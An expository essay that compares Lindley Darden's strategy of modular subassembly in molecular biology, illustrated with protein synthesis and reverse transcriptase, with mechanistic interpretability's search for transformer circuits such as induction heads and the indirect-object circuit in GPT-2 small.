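# Modular Subassembly and the Parts of a Neural Network: Can Mechanisms Be Built from Known Modules?

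## What are the candidate parts of a neural network?

Modular subassembly is a strategy for discovering how something works. An investigator proposes a mechanism for an unexplained phenomenon by combining kinds of parts that earlier research has described. The philosopher of science Lindley Darden named the strategy, which she found in molecular biology. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, face a similar problem. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computation it produces, so that computation has to be reconstructed afterwards.

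Can investigators assemble a network's mechanisms from modules they already know, and does the way they divide the network into parts determine which mechanism they find? The second question is more pressing for networks than for cells, because a cell has physical parts such as membranes and molecules, while a trained network is a few billion numbers that investigators can divide in several defensible ways.

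### Mechanisms, parts and pieces

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. A description needs both. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities and provide the explanation, so if nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there.

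A part of a mechanism must contribute to the phenomenon that the mechanism explains. If a heart is cut into one-centimetre cubes, each cube is a piece of the heart, but none contributes to pumping in the way a valve does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) states that the phenomenon being explained determines what belongs to the mechanism, so one system can have different parts for different phenomena. Some philosophers add further requirements. On a view that goes back to Herbert Simon, the interactions inside a part should be stronger than those between the part and its neighbours. Stuart Glennan proposed that it should be possible, in principle, to take a part out of its mechanism and study its properties in another context. Glennan's requirement is perhaps too strong for short-lived biochemical parts, but anyone who wants to reuse a part in a second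 mechanism needs something like it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mutual manipulability, Carl Craver's test for telling a working part from an idle piece. A candidate passes if it lies inside the system, interfering with it changes the phenomenon, and producing or altering the phenomenon changes what the candidate does. Interpretability researchers routinely perform both kinds of intervention when they disable a piece of a network and watch the output, and when they vary the input and record the piece's activity. Passing is good evidence that a piece is a working part, but failing is weaker evidence that it is idle, because the test states only a sufficient condition and some genuine components do not meet it.

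### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at every token position.

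Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and made it the centre of their account. A layer has two stages, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention stage has made its addition. Apply the equation layer after layer and the final stream turns out to be the original token vector plus the output of every attention and MLP stage along the way. It is a running sum. A last matrix converts the total at each position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token. (The equation leaves out a normalising step, which analysts mostly fold into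 the neighbouring matrices.)

Researchers say that a stage "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. A stage reads by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix that extracts some of its information. It writes by multiplying its result by a second matrix, which produces a vector of the right length to add to the stream. Because stages only add to the stream, a stage in layer 20 can directly use what a stage in layer 3 contributed. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output matrix of the earlier stage by the input matrix of the later one and called the product "virtual weights", a measure of how strongly the two stages connect across the layers between them.

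The attention stage consists of several heads that run in parallel, and it is the only place where information passes from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the stream and a key vector for every position it may draw on. The dot product of query and key gives a match score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then computes a value vector for each of those positions, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. In standard descriptions, the heads' averages are joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results, which is the main argument for treating a head as a unit. They also showed that a head contains two separable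 operations, so it may itself be two parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives.

The MLP stage works on each position alone. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_1$, which typically gives about four times as many numbers as the stream has, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$ to return to the stream. Each of the numbers in the middle is a neuron. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $u_i$ for the matching column of $W_2$, and the output of the stage, apart from a constant, is

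$$\sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed vector $u_i$ to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A neuron is to its MLP roughly what a head is to its attention stage.

### From a few hundred parts to a few hundred thousand

The architecture thus offers at least two lists of parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts both for several open models. On the coarse list, each part is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 of them. On the fine list, each part is a single MLP neuron, and the models in the study have between 229,376 and 350,208. An explanation that uses a tenth of the parts would name 23 components of Gemma on the coarse list and more than 20,000 neurons on the fine one. The fine list also leaves out attention heads. They still operate, but what they do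 cannot appear as a step in the mechanism.

Other candidates come from analyzing the network's activations or weights rather than from its architecture. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained on a layer's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, and the person who trains it chooses how many directions the dictionary contains. Another line of work divides the weights into components. The component basis of an investigation is the list of parts the investigator chooses before searching for a mechanism.

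In linear algebra, a basis is a choice of coordinates. Turning the grid on a map changes a point's coordinates without moving the point. Similarly, a different set of axes gives different numbers for the same vector of activations. A basis is privileged when the network's own arithmetic depends on that particular set of axes.

The choice of axes matters in the middle of an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs 3 and −1, and the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the result is 3 and 0. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input has coordinates of about 1.4 and 2.8. Both are positive, so ReLU along the new axes would change nothing, and turning the axes back would return 3 and −1. An analyst who rotates the neuron axes is therefore describing a different network.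 Many recent models use a gated MLP, which also multiplies neurons by a second set of numbers, but it does this neuron by neuron, so the choice of axes still matters.

In the residual stream the axes make no such difference. Suppose an engineer rotates every vector that any stage adds to the stream, and compensates by applying the reverse rotation inside every matrix that takes its input from there. If $R$ is the rotation, an earlier output matrix becomes $RW_{\text{out}}$, a later input matrix becomes $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}$, and their product is

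$$W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}RW_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}},$$

exactly as before. The model's outputs do not change, though every number in the stream has. As Elhage and colleagues concluded, the stream has no privileged basis, and coordinate 500 of it has no better claim to be a part than any slanting direction. Much the same goes for the value vectors within a head, where only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result.

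A privileged basis is a reason to examine neurons first, but it does not guarantee that each neuron has one job. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Dimensions are scarce in a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

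### Circuits, and how to test them

Once the parts are fixed, the network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the parts. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first can enter the input of the second. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circuits for a task, which researchers find by averaging over a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. Both kinds describe a mechanism only in part, because they give its entities and connections but not its activities. By Machamer and colleagues' standard, a full description must also include what each node does.

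The basic experimental tool is ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with something uninformative, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing how the output gets worse. The replacement may be zero or the part's average activity over many inputs. The choice matters when a head adds nearly the same vector to the stream whatever the prompt, and later layers rely on that constant. Zeroing the head then does damage unrelated to the task, while substituting the average does almost none. Ablating any large enough set of parts hurts a network somewhat, so Li and Subramani compared ablating each circuit with ablating a random set containing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks.

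Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from another run of the same network. Take the prompt "Anna and Peter sat down to eat, and Peter passed the salt to", which calls for "Anna". Change the second "Peter" to "Anna" and the right answer becomes "Peter". The two prompts share almost everything except the fact that decides the answer. The experimenter runs both, then reruns the first with one head's activation copied in from the second. With $M$ for the measure of performance, here the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Peter", the effect of a set of parts $S$ on prompt $x$ is

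$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ stands for the copied activations. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the head accounts for 3 logits of it. Path patching applies the same formula to a single edge, so that the copied activation reaches one later part and no other.

The choice of parts affects the evidence researchers can collect, even before they propose a mechanism. Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every part it tests, which is practical for 234 parts but not for a few hundred thousand parts over a thousand prompts. Researchers who work with fine-grained parts therefore tend to use edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Barez and colleagues caution that this is a first-order approximation and may miss nonlinear effects and interactions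 between parts.

Two scores then grade the circuit as a whole. Let $m(G)$ be the average performance of the intact network, $m(C)$ the performance when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit $C$, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with every part ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces by itself:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

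Completeness asks whether the circuit has left working parts behind. A simple version ablates the circuit, keeps everything else, and counts what survives against it:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(C) = 1 - F(G \setminus C).$$

Names for these measures vary. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" and "necessity" for similar ratios without the baseline term. They use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for, measured for instance by the fraction of prompts on which intervening on those parts has a sizeable effect. The baseline is worth keeping because a network that guesses on a question with two possible answers scores 50 per cent, so without the baseline an empty circuit would appear to account for half the behaviour.

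Suppose the intact network prefers "Anna" by 4.0 logits on average and has no preference when everything is ablated, so $m(\varnothing) = 0$. A proposed circuit of twelve heads gives a preference of 3.6 on its own, so its faithfulness is 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. With only those heads ablated, the network still prefers "Anna" by 1.2, so the circuit's completeness is 1 − 1.2/4.0 = 0.7. The circuit alone produces 90% of the original preference, and the rest of the network alone produces 30%. These shares add up to more than 100%, as one would expect if some parts outside the circuit duplicate the work of parts inside it.

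Faithfulness and completeness can each mislead when used alone. Suppose the circuit includes a head that finishes the computation but omits an earlier head that supplies its input. Ablating the circuit still destroys the behaviour, so completeness is a perfect 1, and only the poor faithfulness shows that something is missing.

A stricter check for completeness is to remove the same part from the circuit and from the intact network and compare the damage. Suppose that deleting one of the dozen heads lowers the circuit's score from 3.6 to 0.4 but the intact network's only from 4.0 to 2.8. Something outside the circuit is then compensating for the lost head. Such backups are one reason Barez and colleagues find that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

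## How do molecular biologists build a mechanism from known modules?

Researchers can use faithfulness and completeness to evaluate a proposed circuit, but not to come up with one. Biologists have a longer record of proposing mechanisms. In *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, Darden (2002) divides discovery into construction, evaluation and revision. She concentrates on construction, in which a scientist goes from a puzzling phenomenon to a first hypothesis about its mechanism. She describes modular subassembly alongside two other strategies, schema instantiation and forward/backward chaining, which help with the parts of the mechanism that no known module covers.

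Darden claims only that the scientists in her examples could have reasoned this way, not that they did. She calls the strategies "compiled hindsight", because she extracted them from historical episodes, and "advisory", because a scientist may try all of them on a problem and make no progress. Cases collected like this can show that a strategy is able to produce a good hypothesis, but not how often it produces a bad one, because they were not chosen to be representative.

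### Outline, sections and gaps

A schema is an abstract description of a mechanism with places left open for detail. Darden's example is selection, in which variants arise, they face a challenge from their environment, and some benefit more than others. If the variants are Galapagos finches with beaks of different sizes and the challenge is a drought that leaves only hard seeds, the schema describes how stout beaks spread. If the variants are cells of the immune system, the schema becomes clonal selection, the theory that the body produces many different antibody-making cells and multiplies those that happen to fit an invader. Filling in a schema is called instantiation, and a scientist can do it one part at a time.

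A historian can make a schema by stripping the details from an old theory, or a scientist can borrow one from a similar mechanism in the same or a neighbouring field. Darden cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who watched molecular biologists at work and found that they drew on closely related mechanisms in research and kept distant analogies for teaching. A scientist can also list the jobs a mechanism must do and work out later what does them.

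Modular subassembly starts from the components instead. Darden's list of modules includes types of receptor, neurotransmitter and enzyme, as well as control components such as repressors, which switch genes off. Carl Craver and Darden defined a module more carefully in their book *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013). Understanding Society's *Craver on mechanisms methodology* (2014), a blog essay on the book, quotes their definition: "interconnected entities and activities that have a particular function". By this definition a module includes what its entities do, so an idle enzyme molecule is hardly a module.

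Chaining works at a finer grain, one step at a time. An investigator can reason forward, from the properties of the things present at one stage to what they could do next, or backward, from a later stage to what must have produced it. In *The Product Guides the Process*, Darden, Pal and colleagues (2017) call the clues for reasoning forward activity-enabling properties and the clues for reasoning backward activity signatures. For example, the electric charges on a DNA base enable it to pair with a complementary base, so an investigator who finds an unpaired base can guess the next step. Weakly bonded molecules are a signature of this pairing, so an investigator who finds them can infer that it has already happened.

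The schema outlines the mechanism, modules fill in sections of it, and chaining closes the remaining gaps. A gap is a place where the account lacks productive continuity, Darden's requirement that each stage give rise to the next. The order of work is flexible, and a scientist with no schema or familiar modules can still chain outward from any stage they know something about. Modular subassembly, by contrast, requires modules that someone has already worked out.

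### Protein synthesis

A protein is a string of amino acids, and a cell stores their order in its DNA as a sequence of chemical units called bases. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, and a particle called a ribosome attaches to it. Small transfer RNAs bring amino acids to the ribosome and pair with the messenger RNA's bases, which puts the amino acids in the right order. Biologists knew very little of this in the early 1950s.

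Biochemists began with a schema that had served them well for other reactions that consume energy:

$$\text{reactants} + \text{energy} + \text{enzymes} \to \text{high-energy intermediate} + \text{enzymes} \to \text{product}.$$

An early hypothesis fitted protein synthesis into the schema for a chemical reaction. This schema accounts for the energy needed to bond amino acids together, but as Darden points out, it has no role for DNA or RNA, which are neither reactants nor products. It also doesn't explain the order of the amino acids, so biologists had to devise another schema and add it to the chemical one. James Watson had sketched one in 1952 that began with DNA and ended with protein. Between them was an unknown stage in which RNA carried the pattern of bases to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

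In *Mechanisms and Models*, Darden (2008) classifies the stages in such sketches by how much is known about them. A black box is a stage whose components and function are both unknown. A grey box has a known or conjectured function but unknown components, and a glass box has components supported by good evidence. Watson's middle stage was a grey box, and two groups of scientists worked towards it from opposite ends of the mechanism.

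The biochemists Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland reasoned backward from the finished protein. Its amino acids are joined by strong covalent bonds, and forming such bonds takes energy, so the step just before must involve a high-energy intermediate. They isolated the intermediate and found it attached to RNA, which their reaction schema gave them no reason to expect. Molecular biologists meanwhile reasoned forward from the double helix. If the order of bases in DNA fixes the order of bases in RNA, then the RNA could fix the order of amino acids. Both lines of work led to the several types of RNA, which come between DNA and protein in the mechanism.

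In the mid-1950s biologists assumed that the ribosome's own RNA was the template that carried the order of the bases. This assumption came into doubt when they found that the proportions of the four bases in ribosomal RNA did not match those in DNA. In 1959 Francis Crick worked systematically through ways to save the hypothesis, changing one component of the DNA → RNA step at a time. He had located the fault correctly, but he considered only repairs that used known components. Darden notes that his list left out the possibility that proved correct, a further type of RNA that nobody had yet found. Tracer experiments soon gave direct evidence of this messenger RNA.

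Discovering the mechanism of protein synthesis seems to have involved rather little modular subassembly. Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, name two general strategies in the episode, schema instantiation and chaining. The missing pieces were new types of RNA, which biologists could not use as known modules because no one had described them yet. By about 1970 biologists had worked out the details, and DNA → RNA → protein itself became a module they could insert wherever a larger mechanism needed a protein.

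### Reverse transcriptase

That same year, David Baltimore and Howard Temin found a module that works in the opposite direction, an enzyme called reverse transcriptase that copies RNA into DNA. Perkel's *The Discovery of Reverse Transcriptase* describes how the two young investigators upset molecular biology's "central dogma", in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein. Baltimore, a 32-year-old virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying how RNA viruses replicate their genomes and suspected that an enzyme was associated with the virus. Temin was at the University of Wisconsin.

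It explained how retroviruses reproduce. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA, and reverse transcriptase makes a DNA copy that ends up in the DNA of the host cell. The host then treats the viral genes as its own, transcribing them into RNA and making viral proteins. Darden writes the schema as

$$\text{RNA} \to \text{DNA} \to \text{RNA} \to \text{protein},$$

which is the new module placed in front of the old one. The textbook schema survived everywhere else. Biologists treated retroviruses as a special case and added the extra step for them alone.

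The enzyme expanded what biologists could propose well beyond viruses. If the only known ways of passing on a sequence are DNA → DNA, DNA → RNA and RNA → protein, no chain of these steps starts at RNA and ends at DNA. Adding RNA → DNA makes such chains possible. Biologists could now assemble a new family of hypotheses, in which something that happens to an organism feeds back into its genes through RNA.

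Such hypotheses were useful to biologists because of an old contrast between selective and instructive mechanisms. In a selective mechanism, organisms vary first and the environment then sorts them. An instructive mechanism would avoid the wasteful production of variants, because the organism would take an instruction from its surroundings, form an adaptation in response and pass it on to its descendants. That requires a way to change the hereditary material to match the adaptation, and Darden observes that few people in the history of biology have managed to propose one. Reverse transcriptase was a candidate for making such a change.

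In 1988, John Cairns and his colleagues reported that *E. coli* bacteria under an environmental challenge seemed to produce more of the mutations that would help them, on top of the usual random ones. They called this directed mutation. In one mechanism they suggested, the cell makes variant RNAs, monitors which of them succeeds, and uses the enzyme reverse transcriptase to copy the successful one back into DNA. Nobody worked out how the monitoring could happen, so that step stayed a black box. Later experiments found that reverse transcriptase played no role in directed mutation, and Darden reports that the 1988 mechanism was disproved. Researchers went on looking for explanations of the phenomenon that didn't involve the enzyme.

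Edward Steele and his colleagues went further in 1998, proposing a mechanism that combines selective and instructive modules. The proposed mechanism begins with ordinary clonal selection, in which the body selects antibodies that work. Retroviruses assumed to be in the animal's own genome then pick up RNA copies of the antibody gene and carry them to the germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm. There, reverse transcriptase copies the gene into DNA that the offspring will inherit. Darden called the proposal "a wild idea" that had yet to receive much supporting evidence when she wrote.

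Darden's 2002 paper puts reverse transcriptase into three mechanisms, of which only the retroviral one was established. In *Discovering Mechanisms*, Darden (2001) describes hypotheses as passing through stages from how-possibly to how-plausibly to how-actually. A how-possibly hypothesis describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually hypothesis describes the one that does. Modular subassembly produces how-possibly hypotheses. To get further, scientists must test the steps and repair the ones that fail.

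A familiar module can make a how-possibly hypothesis look better supported than it is. By 1988 nobody doubted that reverse transcriptase existed or that it copied RNA into DNA. This was evidence about one component of Cairns's mechanism, but it didn't show that the component was doing this job in these bacteria. Darden borrows a relevant distinction from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, between independent support for parts of a model and a successful test of what the whole model predicts. Anybody who assembles a hypothesis from well-studied parts already has plenty of the first kind of support, but still needs to test what the whole hypothesis predicts.

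### Libraries of modules

Craver and Darden's 2013 book makes the stock of known modules central to discovery. In the passages that Understanding Society quotes, they say that scientists usually begin with a "store" of accepted types of mechanism. This store and the phenomenon together define the space of possible explanations, and scientists use experiments to eliminate regions of it. Craver and Darden argue that most discoveries stay within the kinds of mechanism a field already knows, though occasionally a Darwin or a Harvey introduces a wholly new kind. Crick's 1959 list shows the limits of relying on known kinds, since the store he searched did not yet contain the answer.

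Darden had already sketched in 2001 how a computer might use such a store. Her system has a library of schemas and components, a simulator, and a "discoverer" that generates, evaluates and revises proposals. The later work with biologists applied the idea to medicine. In *Harnessing formal concepts of biological mechanism to analyze human disease*, Darden, Kundu and colleagues (2018) report that more than a tenth of the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, used the term "mechanism" in 2017. They also note that almost no software existed for searching or reasoning about mechanisms.

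Darden and colleagues traced the mechanism of cystic fibrosis in a 2017 paper. The most common mutation among American patients deletes three bases from the gene for CFTR, a protein that carries chloride ions across cell membranes. Near the start of the chain, Darden and colleagues insert protein synthesis as a ready-made module, which turns the altered gene into a protein with one amino acid missing. The protein misfolds. The cell destroys some copies and releases others, so too little working protein reaches the lungs, pancreas and sweat glands. Each of these steps has good evidence. Researchers still dispute how the shortage leads to thick mucus in the lungs, and the paper's diagram marks that part with black boxes and red lines to show low confidence.

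A module doesn't always go in the same place in a mechanism. A mutation that changes an amino acid acts through protein synthesis almost at once, but a mutation in DNA where a regulatory protein binds acts through it only after other steps. An investigator who takes a module from the library still has to work out which step it might fill.

Darden and colleagues also label the arrows in their diagrams with the modules. These labels specify the activities that causal graphs, like neural-network circuits, leave out.

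### Four conditions on a module

Darden does not list the requirements a module must meet, but we can infer four from her account by asking what would make the strategy fail. Investigators must be able to recognise a module of a known type. The type must recur in more than one mechanism. It must act in a new setting as it did in the old one, and investigators must be able to predict what it will do in combination with other modules. Reverse transcriptase is her main example, so it is a fair test of all four requirements.

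A reverse transcriptase is easy to recognise by its activity. Biologists can supply the enzyme with RNA and the building blocks of DNA, and see whether DNA appears. They can also recognise related enzymes by their structure, although structure and activity don't always go together. Takemura reports in *Reverse Transcriptase with Proofreading Capabilities Created* that researchers took a DNA polymerase, an enzyme that normally copies DNA, and turned it into a reverse transcriptase through rounds of laboratory selection. For modular subassembly, the enzyme's activity matters rather than its ancestry, because filling a gap in a mechanism requires a part that does a certain job.

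The enzyme also recurs far outside the viruses where Baltimore and Temin found it. Yale Scientific's *MarathonRT* (2018) describes a family of reverse transcriptases that works with group II introns, mobile stretches of genetic material in bacteria, fungi and plants. Biologists have reason to expect such recurrence because evolution, in Darden's phrase, often works by "copy and edit". Organisms inherit old modules and put altered versions to new uses. Her 2008 chapter cites homeobox genes, which control the development of the front and back of a fruit fly's body. Biologists used the fly's DNA as a probe and quickly found almost identical sequences in mice and humans. When two distantly related species share a mechanism, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it, in which case its other descendants probably have it too.

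Common descent makes modules likely to recur but does not guarantee it in any particular case. Gregor Mendel tried to extend his results on peas to hawkweed and failed because, as botanists later learned, hawkweed can reproduce asexually. Darden still recommends generalising boldly and then looking for exceptions, which seems right in biology. The advice applies less obviously to neural networks. Two networks trained from separate random starting weights have no common ancestor, so there must be some other reason to expect the same module in both, perhaps that they learned similar tasks from similar data.

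The evidence for stable activity is more mixed. Reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA both in a virus and in a test tube, reliably enough that some standard laboratory techniques depend on it. But scientists have also built many artificial relatives of DNA and RNA with altered chemistry, and for most of them the existing reverse transcriptases work poorly or no suitable enzyme is available, according to *Discovery of a novel group of optimal reverse transcriptase enzymes*, a report from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. Takemura explains that the retroviral version also makes mistakes it cannot correct, so the virus mutates easily. Such an enzyme may also do more than copy. In *Separable structural requirements for cDNA synthesis, nontemplated extension, and template jumping*, Pimentel, Upton and Collins (2022) studied a reverse transcriptase from another kind of mobile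 element, and they note that many polymerases also add units to the end of a strand without a template.

Despite this, the enzyme is still usable as a module. A useful library entry would say "copies RNA into DNA, with errors, on natural nucleic acids", and a biologist can rely on it within that range. Few mechanisms outside the molecular sciences would be as reliable. Understanding Society compares DNA mismatch repair, which works in much the same way everywhere, with free riding among striking workers, which may wreck one strike and barely affect another. An investigator can recognise a module of the second sort in case after case and still learn little from it about the next one.

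Reverse transcriptase does worst as a module when it has to be combined with others. The retrovirus is a favourable case, because the enzyme's output is DNA, which is the input to the host's machinery for making proteins. Even there, the virus needs another enzyme, integrase, to splice the DNA copy into the host's chromosome. Cairns's proposal lacked the upstream module, because nothing was known that could pick out the successful RNA and pass it to reverse transcriptase. Steele needed a carrier to collect the right RNA and deliver it to the right cells. Knowing what reverse transcriptase does with an RNA molecule doesn't help establish whether the molecule reaches it.

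A mechanism built from a known module can be incomplete even when the module works as expected. Biologists knew that *E. coli* controls its genes for digesting lactose with a repressor, a protein that sits on the DNA and blocks those genes until lactose binds to it and makes it fall off. They could apply the same idea to the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, except that tryptophan helps the repressor attach. Darden recounts that when biologists tested this, they found a working repressor, but some results didn't fit, and they had to add a second control mechanism, attenuation, which had no counterpart in the lactose system.

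Mechanisms are harder to build for diseases with many causes. Statistical studies link Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, to more than 160 places in the genome. Darden and colleagues drew a chain of modules for one variant at one of these places, with several branches still in doubt. They expect that researchers will need many more such chains and will then have to discover how the chains' products interact.

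## Has a network's behaviour ever been explained by assembling known modules?

Interpretability researchers know a few modules well enough to recognise them in different networks. The best known is the induction head. Later studies found it inside larger circuits, and parts of those circuits turned up again in other tasks, so researchers have some known modules from which to build explanations. It is less clear whether anyone has used modular subassembly as Darden describes it, by proposing a mechanism from known modules before looking for it. Most of the researchers below found a circuit by experiment and recognised some of its parts afterwards.

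### The induction head

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Quill" followed "Ada" earlier and "Ada" has just appeared again, the head raises the logit for "Quill". Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in 2021 in two-layer networks without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for it in 34 transformers of different sizes. Although the module is named after a single head, it needs two heads in different layers.

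Suppose the text so far is "Ada Quill met Ada", with each word a single token. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at "Quill" then contains information about both "Quill" and the token before it, "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" computes a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Ada". The key at "Quill" matches this query, so the head puts most of its attention there and copies the token, which adds to the logit for "Quill".

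The match depends on the quantity

$$(W_Q\, e_{\text{Ada}}) \cdot (W_K W_{OV}\, e_{\text{Ada}}),$$

where $e_{\text{Ada}}$ is the vector for "Ada", $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices of the previous-token head, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices of the induction head. In a trained network this number is large when both vectors belong to the same token, whichever token that is, and small otherwise. The two heads can therefore complete "Ada Quill" without ever having met the name in training. A one-layer network cannot do it this way, because no earlier stage has written the previous token into the stream for the key to pick up.

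Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the network can't rely on phrases it has memorised. An induction head, like reverse transcriptase, is easy to recognise by its activity.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed the much broader hypothesis that induction heads perform most in-context learning, which they measure as the improvement in a model's predictions as the text gets longer. In every multi-layer model they studied, the heads form during a short stretch early in training, and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. When they altered the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed too. Ablation supports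 the hypothesis in small models, but for large ones they had mainly correlations, and they describe the case as circumstantial.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence for bigger networks by ablating every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while they learned to predict artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest, though it stayed above chance. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect. Predicting these sequences is close to the task that defines an induction head, so the result is better evidence that the heads copy patterns than that they account for in-context learning in general.

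### The indirect-object circuit

By 2022 researchers had described one module well and could ask whether it was part of a larger mechanism. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Anna and Peter sat down to eat, and Peter passed the salt to". A simple procedure gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out this procedure, and sorted the heads into seven classes.

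| Class of head | What it does in the example | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies "Peter" forward to the next token, "sat" | Known, as half of the induction mechanism |
| Induction | At the second "Peter", attends to "sat" | Known |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "Peter", attends to the first | Named in this study |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the prompt, steers the name movers away from "Peter" | Named in this study |
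| Name mover | At the end, attends to "Anna" and copies it to the output | Named in this study |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to | Named in this study |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if an experimenter ablates the name movers | Named in this study |

So two of the seven classes were known types, but nobody assembled the circuit from them. Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to find the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. Darden calls this backward chaining. The induction heads appeared at the third step, when the researchers found that some heads at the second "Peter" attend to the token after the first "Peter".

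The next step was a small example of researchers using a known module to find other components. An induction head needs input from a previous-token head, so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that act on the induction heads' keys at "sat". They found two, both of which attend mainly to the previous token.

The induction heads were doing an unfamiliar job, however. A typical induction head would raise the logit for "sat", which doesn't help choose between two names. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a record of where the first "Peter" is. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences in which the position information differed. This caused at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Output from sentences with a different name in the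 same position caused less than 8 per cent as much.

An investigator whose library defined an induction head as a head that predicts the token that followed the current one last time would have had no reason to try one here. The attention pattern was the same as in the original setting, but the output was used differently. A better entry would describe the attention pattern and the use of the output separately, much as Elhage and colleagues separated the matrices that determine where a head attends from those that determine what it moves.

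The finished circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the network's preference for the correct name. It did less well on completeness, which Wang and colleagues tested by searching for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole network differently. The worst group opened a gap of 3.09 logits, compared with an original preference of 3.56. They also predicted that if the network relies on spotting duplicates, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Inserting a sentence that repeated this name raised the network's error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while with a sentence that repeated the other name the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

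### The same heads on a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the indirect-object circuit is also used for other tasks. They pointed out that if a network solves every task in a different way, a collection of circuits is no easier to understand than the network. They chose a task in which the prompt lists three objects, for instance a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. They knew the task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy of picking one item from several in the prompt and copying it. Their choice was therefore a rough prediction that the circuit would be reused, though in a favourable case.

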